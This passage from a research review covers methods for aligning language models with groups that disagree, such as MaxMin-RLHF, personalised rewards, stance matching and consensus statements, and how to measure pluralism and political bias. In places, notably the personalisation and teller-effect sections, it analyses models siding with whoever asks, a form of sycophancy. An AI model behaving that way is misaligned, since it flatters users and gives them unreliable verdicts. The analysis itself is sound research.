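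The experiments also tested how best to use human labels for groups that are rare in pretraining data. Labels on the questions where the model was least certain of a group's values generalised better than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions. For example, if a model already reliably predicts that soakers dislike being called lazy, a label on whether they mind someone else washing their dishes would be more useful than another label about laziness.

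This depends on the model being uncertain about the answers it gets wrong. Durmus and colleagues' model, for example, was fairly certain that a Russian would condemn sex between unmarried adults, although most Russians in the survey didn't. A developer who asked people only about the model's least certain answers could easily miss a mistake like that.

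## Combining ratings that disagree

Suppose a developer has recruited both washers and soakers and had them rate answers from both sides. The developer still has to decide how the model should handle their disagreement. Ordinary RLHF fits one score to all the raters' choices, which favours the side with more raters when there are only two answers. Researchers have proposed several other objectives that could use the same ratings to protect the group that fares worst, learn a separate score for each person, fix how often each view appears, or look for one statement that everybody can endorse. An objective that improves one kind of coherence often makes another worse.

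### Protecting the worst-off group

Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another. Answer A is worth 1.0 to the larger group and 0 to the smaller one, while answer B, a compromise, is worth 0.7 to both. A's average value across users is 0.8 and B's is 0.7, so a developer who maximises the average picks A. A developer who maximises the value to the worst-off group picks B, because the smaller group then gets 0.7 instead of 0.

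Averaging switches the choice to B once the smaller group exceeds 30% of users, while a majority vote switches only at 50%. The worst-case rule picks B however small the group is, so it would make 99% of users give up 0.3 each to benefit the other 1%.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-case rule into a training method. The developer needs to know which choices came from the same rater and how many groups to look for, but not who belongs to which group. The method starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Reinforcement learning maximises

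min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the score for group u. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest average score and moves the language model towards what that group prefers.

The researchers first tested this on film reviews written by GPT-2, with simulated raters. In the training data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the same review can satisfy both groups, whereas no answer can fully satisfy two flatmates who disagree about whether soaking is acceptable.

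A larger test used Tülu 2, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was ten times as large, that figure fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers tested three pairs of groups. For one of these pairs, the table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original.

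| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 56% | 52% |
| Pooled reward, first group ten times as large | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin | 58% | 60% |

MaxMin seems to have learned its rewards from equal groups, so the first row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin did better in that comparison for both groups, but its advantage was smaller in the other two pairs, and 50 test instructions are too few to measure such differences precisely.

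MaxMin works less well when the worst-off group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the smaller the minority, the less MaxMin's reviews suited it. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. MaxMin learns each group's reward only from that group's choices, so for a 5% minority it can use just 50 of every 1,000 comparisons.

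Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use everyone's choices to learn a common set of features, and use each group's own choices only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. If washers and soakers both value tact, all their choices help train the reward model to detect it, and the soakers' few choices are needed only to estimate how much weight they give to tact and other features. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin and helped most when the minority was small. It would probably help less if the minority cared about something that the majority's choices reveal nothing about, as with the Pell Grant.

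A more basic difficulty is that the worst-case rule compares scores between groups, and people's choices don't make those scores comparable. The Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores within a group. In the example, adding one point to both of the smaller group's scores would give it 1.0 for A and 1.7 for B without changing any predicted choice. But the lowest score would then be 1.0 under A and 0.7 under B, so the rule would pick A instead of B. The developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group, because collecting more comparisons between answers can't determine it.

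Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing the groups' losses. With DPO, a group's loss measures how badly the model predicts which answers the group prefers, and adding a constant to the group's scores doesn't change that loss. During training, the method gives more weight to groups that have accumulated larger losses. But if a group's members disagree with each other, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, so the method could give that group extra weight without improving the model's predictions of its preferences.

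The method needs a group label for every comparison and adds it to the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on simulated groups and on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small model Gemma-2B. Compared with the same training without the extra weights, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. However, they treated the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one, so the training data left out minority views within each country. Because the prompt named the country, the experiment tested steerability, not which answer the model would give to someone who hadn't said where they were from.

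The researchers found little advantage when groups were similar in size and difficulty, and accept that a pure worst-case rule may lower average performance too much, so they suggest blending it with the ordinary objective. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) supports this kind of compromise. It compared taking the minimum, average or maximum of the groups' rewards with a rule that adapts the weights. The adaptive rule served the worst-off group better than averaging did, while taking the maximum sometimes raised the average score but lowered that group's. The paper's fairness index measures only how similar the groups' scores are, so an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as perfectly fair.

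If it works, worst-case training should mainly improve joint acceptability, since it steers the model away from answers that one group finds intolerable. It may narrow the range of views, because a model that always gives the compromise never gives the answer that 80% of users like best. Verdict consistency should change little if the model doesn't know the user's group. If the prompt includes a group label, the model could give people from different groups different verdicts on the same dispute.

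### A separate score for each person

When people want opposite things, a developer can also stop looking for a single score and learn one for each person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) does this by giving the reward model a short list of numbers, z, that summarises the person:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, z) = σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

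*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes how the method estimates z. A language model first converts several of a person's earlier choices into numbers. An encoder network reads these and produces a bell-shaped distribution over possible values of z. The reward model then takes a value drawn from that distribution and tries to predict the person's other choices. Both networks learn together by maximising

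E[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the encoder's estimate for this person and p(z) is the starting assumption for everyone. The second term discourages the encoder from inferring an extreme profile from a handful of choices.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that during training the method needs to know which choices came from the same person. It proposes a successor that learns from anonymous ratings. This would protect raters' privacy, but it seems to conflict with the proof that choices between two answers can't identify different types of annotator. The successor presumably has to get the missing information from assumptions about how preferences relate to the language model's internal representations.

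Other recent methods also make strong assumptions about how people differ. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several that describe everyone's preferences with a small number of shared dimensions. These methods can estimate a new user's preferences from only a few choices, but the reward model may be inaccurate for someone whose preferences don't fit those dimensions.

A simpler approach sorts raters into clusters and trains one reward model for each. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that this raised accuracy in predicting choices from 47%, with a single pooled model, to 68%. The evidence is weak because the 60 raters were simulated, the researchers didn't train a language model on the rewards, and the pooled model did worse than chance. The researchers also attribute the pooled model's failure to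 a dominant majority, although the three simulated groups had 20 members each.

Those simulated raters disagreed about whether answers should be concise, detailed or technical. Giving each person their preferred style does no harm to anyone else, but personalising verdicts is riskier. Suppose the reference model answers "soaking is fine" and "soaking is inconsiderate" equally often, but the soaker's score is two points higher for the first answer and the washer's is two points higher for the second. At β = 1, the soaker gets the first answer 88% of the time and the washer gets it 12% of the time. If each asks once, they get the same verdict only 21% of the time, compared with 50% under the reference model. At β = 0.1, they would almost never get the same verdict.

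This is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result, but it shows how personalisation could produce the same behaviour as sycophancy. Personalisation would also give each user a narrower range of views, even as the range across all users widened, and each flatmate might not find the other's answer acceptable. A developer could reduce the risk by letting z affect tone, length and detail but not the verdict, unless the user has asked for help arguing one side. That requires separating style from substance in the reward, which may be difficult when a gentler answer is also a more favourable one.

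### Fixing how often each view appears

A developer can decide how often the model should express each view instead of changing whose scores count. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* argues that the model should express each view in proportion to the number of evaluators who hold it. Ordinary RLHF gives only the more popular answer even when support is split almost evenly. The paper points out that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a model whose answers people would prefer to any rival model's, does the same.

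Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the shares in a method called stance-distribution matching. For each question, the developer specifies a target q, such as 60% of answers against soaking and 40% in favour. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective subject to

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

where p gives the shares of the model's answers that express each view, and ε is how far they may depart from the target. The method needs no information about who the raters are. It does need a way to tell which view an answer expresses, and someone has to justify the target.

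Dierking and colleagues prove that the ideal model under this constraint is

π*(y) = π_RLHF(y) × p*(s) / p_RLHF(s)

where s is the view that answer y expresses, p*(s) is that view's share after the correction, and p_RLHF(s) is its share under ordinary RLHF. The correction multiplies the probability of every answer expressing the same view by the same factor. If a tactful defence of soaking was ten times as likely as a rude one under ordinary RLHF, it still is, but both may have become more common.

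A second theorem gives the new shares. If λ is the weight of a penalty that has the same effect as the constraint, then

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, with a = λ / (λ + β)

so the result lies between the RLHF shares and the target. In the flatmates' example, 60% of raters prefer "soaking is inconsiderate", and the reference model gives both answers equally often. The table shows how often the ideal model would give the majority's answer if the target were also 60%.

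| Weight of the penalty, λ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary RLHF) | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 68% | 69% |
| 10 | 61% | 61% |

When λ is 1, reducing β hardly affects the minority's share. Dierking and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed λ, a view included in the target never disappears just because β is reduced. But a weak penalty or a large gap in reward can still leave that view with a tiny share.

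The version they trained differs from the one in the theorems. Estimating the shares for each question would require many answers to every prompt, so they combine the answers to all questions about a value, such as deference to authority. A language model decides which questions concern that value and rates each answer from 1 to 7. During training, an answer with rating s earns an additional

log q(s) − log p̂(s)

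where p̂(s) is the recent share of answers with that rating. If the target for a rating is 25% and only 5% of recent answers have it, the next such answer earns about 1.6 extra points. The theorems don't cover this version. The model could also meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and always taking the other side on the rest.

They tested it in two runs with an SFT version of Llama 3. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension while setting a target for another.

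| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded side | Career standing and earnings | Enjoyment of recreation |
| Probability of the rewarded side | Rose from 43% to 97% | Rose from 82% to 91% |
| Value with a target | Deference to authority | Individualism |
| Divergence from the target | Fell from 0.58 to 0.24 | Fell from 1.12 to 0.67 |

In both runs, the model learned the rewarded preference and moved closer to the target on the other value. The second run was less successful, partly because many questions about individualism also concerned recreation, so the reward and the target conflicted. The improvement in that run came mainly from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. Dierking and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The same language model rated the answers in training and measured the results, and no people judged whether the answers represented their views.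 The researchers also leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

Stance-distribution matching should widen the range of views a model gives by default, but applying a target to each question would reduce verdict consistency. If the model condemns soaking in 98% of its answers, two flatmates who each ask once hear the same verdict about 96% of the time. If its answers split 60/40, they hear the same verdict only 52% of the time. The disagreement would be random and wouldn't favour whoever was asking. The trained version combines questions, which could avoid this inconsistency if the model always gave the same verdict on soaking and took other sides in other disputes. Neither approach makes an individual answer more acceptable to the people who disagree with it.

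### Rewarding variety for its own sake

A simpler way to get different answers is to reward them for being different. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, sample several answers to a prompt and use a classifier to decide which have the same meaning. They then multiply each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

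Suppose three of four answers condemn soaking, with a quality score of 0.6 each, and one accepts it, with a score of 0.4. Each condemning answer differs from one of the other three, so it earns 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2. The accepting answer differs from all three and keeps its full 0.4. The bonus helps the minority view here, but a suggestion to buy a dishwasher would earn just as much if it had the same quality score, because the formula doesn't depend on whether anybody holds the view.

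The method works well for its intended purpose. On a benchmark that counts answers with different meanings, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced a Llama model's average from 5.3 to 2.1, while training with the bonus raised it to 5.5. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4o, also improved more with the bonus than under ordinary training. A larger Llama model, asked four times for a shop that sells leather wallets, answered "Amazon" every time before training and named three different shops afterwards.

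*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the model numbered roles and rewards each role for answering differently from the others, provided the answer is good enough. After training, a hundred requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, compared with about 18 from the starting model. Leaving out the role number restores the model's normal behaviour, which is useful for questions with one correct answer. The numbers don't stand for any group of people. The researchers chose them partly to avoid assuming which perspectives are desirable.

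Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that varied answers are representative, and note that a narrow set of answers is appropriate when the people concerned largely agree. A diversity bonus does not account for such agreement. It could also leave a minority unrepresented, because the quality score usually comes from a pooled reward model.

### One statement for several sides

Training can also reward agreement directly. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). People wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, then rated statements that a language model had written for their group. A reward model learned to predict each person's ratings, and the system chose the statement predicted to appeal most to the group as a whole. Chakraborty and colleagues cite this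 work as an example of learning several rewards and then combining them.

Participants preferred these statements to the best opinion written by a person in more than 65% of comparisons. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. This is good evidence that the statements reflected what people had written and weren't just agreeable prose.

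Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine added a round of criticism. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The system drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people rated its statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and preferred them 56% of the time. Members' views also tended to converge. The researchers found similar results with a representative UK sample.

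A 56% preference is a modest lead, and preferring one statement to another is weaker than endorsing it. Convergence isn't always an improvement, because a group can agree on something false and the system doesn't check facts. Successful statements took account of dissent but still respected the majority's position, so the minority may have been acknowledged more often than it won concessions. A statement can also win support by being vague. "Flatmates should be considerate about dishes" might please both flatmates but leave it unclear what either should do tonight.

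This approach addresses joint acceptability the most directly of all these, because it asks people on different sides to judge the same text. It should also give a consistent verdict if everyone receives the same statement. It narrows the range of views, although a good statement can describe the remaining disagreement. Applying the method to an ordinary chatbot is a harder problem, because usually only one flatmate talks to it and it would have to predict what the other thinks. It could get that badly wrong, as Anthropic's model did when asked to answer as a Russian.

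## How to measure the effect

Ali and colleagues compared models trained on different groups' ratings and used a language model to score the results. Researchers need separate tests to measure how preference training affects range of views, joint acceptability and verdict consistency, and some of those tests require people from more than one side.

### Distance and coverage

One way to measure a model's range of views is to compare how often it gives each answer with how often people do. The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If people split 60–40 over soaking and the model's answers split 98–2, the distance is 0.38. Researchers should calculate the distance within groups as well as overall. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps two groups' percentages, the overall distance is zero,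 but the distance within each group is 0.6.

This kind of measure works badly when one answer contains several positions, as most of the chat model's answers did in Lake and colleagues' test, so researchers also need to measure what each answer covers.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the census, and gave each of them three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their own view, rated eight models' answers from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"), and voted on each other's statements. Software then grouped people by their votes. A viewpoint counts as covered if its group's average rating is at least 4, and the score for a question is

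coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represents only two of them, the 61% of participants who want stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity, which gives 0.66.

Across all questions, the models averaged 0.39, or 0.48 with weighting. A hypothetical model that covered only the most popular viewpoint on each question would get a weighted score of 0.52, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. So models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The ranking also depended on the questions. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score overall but the lowest on the 15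 most political questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini came first.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's contributions to real discussions into claims and measures coverage, which is how many of those claims a model's answer includes. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, so a test that uses only neutral prompts could miss a loss that many users experience. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) calculates both coverage and a distance for the same clusters of opinions. That seems sensible, because coverage shows whether a view has disappeared and distance shows whether it has become rarer.

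### Why survey answers can mislead

Much of the evidence about whose opinions models match comes from multiple-choice questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tests how much these answers depend on the format. It uses the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies it reviews instructed models to pick one of the four.

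Without that instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to pick an answer, and four of them never did. Of the 100 such replies the researchers read, 63 argued for both sides. Forcing a choice can therefore make a balanced model look partisan.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When the researchers replaced "What is your opinion" with near-synonyms, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so with 14. They then asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened. This one-way change looks more like a habit of agreeing with survey items, or of disagreeing in essays, than a political opinion.

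Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. This is a strict test of a model's stability, since country averages vary less than individual answers. But studies of which country a model resembles rely on these differences between countries.

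Omitting a neutral option can create an apparent bias. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of this kind when they made the model choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using a survey, the Political Compass Test, because it allows large-scale comparison, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different tests. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording. The direction of a lean may be fairly robust even when its size isn't, but we need the size to tell whether preference training made an existing lean stronger.

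A before-and-after comparison should therefore use many wordings, and the change after training should be larger than the variation between wordings and also appear in free text. Comparisons that start from a pretrained model are especially risky. Yang and colleagues, for example, had to give pretrained models a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of a chat prompt, and scored only their coherent answers. Either choice, though reasonable, could account for part of the difference between the pretrained and SFT versions. An SFT model and its preference-trained successor can be compared on identical prompts.

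### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for joint acceptability called *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side, and the same percentage of each side, should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it. To measure this, a researcher surveys people on each side.

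Suppose a researcher shows two answers about the dishes to washers and soakers.

| Answer | Washers who approve | Soakers who approve | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Second | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The averages are equal, but only the second answer treats the two sides alike. If washers also made up 80% of the people surveyed, overall approval would be 80% for the first answer and 65% for the second. A developer who looked only at overall approval would then choose the first answer, which most soakers find unfair.

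Requiring exactly equal approval can be too strict. A third answer with 80% approval from washers and 70% from soakers would fail that test, even though it would please more people on both sides than the second. Stray also describes the target as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. This seems the better rule, and it favours the third answer because both sides reach 70%. Small samples are another reason to allow some difference, since with 100 people on each side, a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance.

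Stray rejects the simpler standard that a chatbot shouldn't change anyone's political views. A model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged would learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie. Equal approval avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide what the sides are. The standard also suits questions of value better than questions of fact, since people who reject an established fact may disapprove of every accurate answer.

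### Slant ratings and developers' tests

People can also rate how partisan an answer seems. In a 2025 study, Westwood and colleagues had people compare pairs of answers for political slant, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these ratings with their own coverage scores for seven models. Raters saw all seven as leaning towards the Democrats. The models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but the two measures clearly differ. A bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

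In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published its own test. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives, such as prompts for persuasive essays in favour of each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers to each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

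| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

This mostly measures steerability, because each request asks for a particular side. It doesn't show which side a model takes by default or whether conservatives would recognise their own case in its essay. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because Claude ran with a system prompt (a standing set of instructions) telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference and that the test covers mainly US politics and single questions.

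*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tests models with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and language that amplifies the user's own slant. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and that charged liberal questions biased the answers most. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, and most conversations aren't political, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles an argument about abortion. Because the five versions of a question differ in content as well as slant, the test can't show whether the model treats the same facts differently.

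Both companies defined good behaviour, trained their models towards it and had their own models grade the results. Anthropic did check its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models with similar training could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades are accurate. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked.

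Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested how well a judging model could replace human raters. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of other models' answers, and asked it to predict a missing rating. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other ratings was off by 0.70, so the judge added little. It ranked models much as people had, but it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet enough to move it from seventh place to second. The method also needs new human ratings for every new question. Judging models are probably good enough to discard weak versions during development, but not to determine whether participants feel represented.

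### What a paired dispute has to control

To test verdict consistency, researchers need pairs of prompts that contain the same facts, as Christian and Mazor's do. Paired retellings like those in ELEPHANT may differ in their facts.

The answer labels can also distort the result, so it's safer to ask the model to name the person in the right, swap the names between versions, and offer "neither" as an option. The set should include some disputes in which almost everyone would blame the user, to detect a model that absolves users whatever they have done.

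Random variation in a model's verdicts is easy to mistake for bias towards whoever is asking. Let p be the probability that the model sides with the washer when the washer asks, and q the probability that it sides with the washer when the soaker asks. The effect of the teller is p − q. If p and q are both 0.6, the flatmates will get contradictory verdicts 48% of the time even though the teller makes no difference. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, they will get contradictory verdicts 82% of the time, and the teller effect is 0.8. Researchers have to sample each flatmate's version many times to tell these cases apart.

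Researchers should count refusals separately. Suppose a model gives two clear verdicts in 60 of 100 disputes, and 30 of those pairs contradict each other. The contradiction rate is 50% among the answered disputes, but it could be anywhere from 30% to 70% across all 100, depending on how the model would have judged the other 40. If preference training makes a model refuse more often, a researcher who drops the refusals could report an improvement that never happened. One solution is to compare the model before and after preference training only on disputes that both versions answered, and to also report the change in refusals.

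### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiment would start from one SFT model and recruit two groups, A and B, who disagree on many contested questions. For each prompt, the researchers would prepare four answers that take different positions, using the negatively correlated sampling that Zhang and colleagues developed. Every rater would choose among the same answers. The researchers would then build three training sets of equal size, for example one with 20,000 comparisons from group A, one with 20,000 from group B, and one with 10,000 from each group.

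The researchers would train a model on each set with an ordinary pooled reward at three KL weights, which makes nine models. A group-aware objective such as MaxMin-RLHF only makes sense for the mixed set, so it adds three more. The rewards should have the same scale so that the KL weights are comparable, and each run needs a few repeats. As controls, a model trained on random choices would show what optimisation does without any real preference, and a model trained on a second sample of group A would show how much results vary between similar raters.

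The prediction from the formula for ideal RLHF could easily mislead someone who tested only the mixed set. Suppose the SFT model condemns soaking in 90% of its answers, and 80% of group A but 20% of group B prefer such answers. The table gives the predicted share of answers that condemn soaking.

| Raters | KL weight 1 | KL weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Both equally | 90% | 90% |
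| Group B | 69% | under 0.1% |

When both groups rate the answers, their preferences cancel out, so the two answers get the same reward and the SFT model's lean doesn't change. A developer who recruited a balanced pool and saw no change might conclude that raters have no influence, even though either group alone would have shifted the model substantially.

People from both groups who had rated none of the training data would judge answers from the SFT model and every trained model, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They would say whether each answer fairly includes their perspective, and their own statements and votes would define the viewpoints for the coverage score. Detecting a rise in approval from 55% to 65% four times out of five would take about 370 people per side for each model, or about 750 per side to compare two models, if each person judged one answer. The researchers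 would also run the swapped disputes, test whether each model can still argue for either side on request, and use Dierking and colleagues' recognition test to help explain any failures. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance. That matters here because there are many wordings, thresholds and models to choose from afterwards.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
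|---|---|
| Models trained on A and B move apart, more so at lower KL weights, and each loses approval in the other group | Optimising for one group's approval favours that group's view |
| The reward models for A and B differ, but the language models all keep the SFT model's lean | The lean comes from earlier training |
| Range of views shrinks with every set of raters, and with random choices too | Optimisation narrows a model whoever the raters are |
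| The teller effect grows about equally with A, B and both | Raters reward agreement with the user |
| With both groups rating, the group-aware model wins more approval from the less satisfied group than the pooled model does | Pooling the ratings does the damage |
| Answers become more alike, but coverage, approval on both sides and steerability hold up | The narrowing does little harm |

More than one of these could be true. The second result would also need to be checked at different KL weights. If the models kept their lean at a high weight but moved apart at a low one, the raters' preferences would matter and the penalty would have been limiting their effect. A group-aware model might also do better simply because it had moved less from the SFT model, so the fair comparison is between models with the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

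The design could also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about who does the rating. People could rate answers to their own disputes in half of the cases, and strangers from the same group could rate the answers in the other half. If the teller effect grew more when people rated answers to their own disputes, that would suggest the growth comes from optimising for the current user's approval rather than the group's.

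The experiment couldn't rule out that the SFT model had already picked up other raters' preferences from machine-written examples. To test for this, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a second SFT model trained only on human-written answers, and compare the two models before any preference training.
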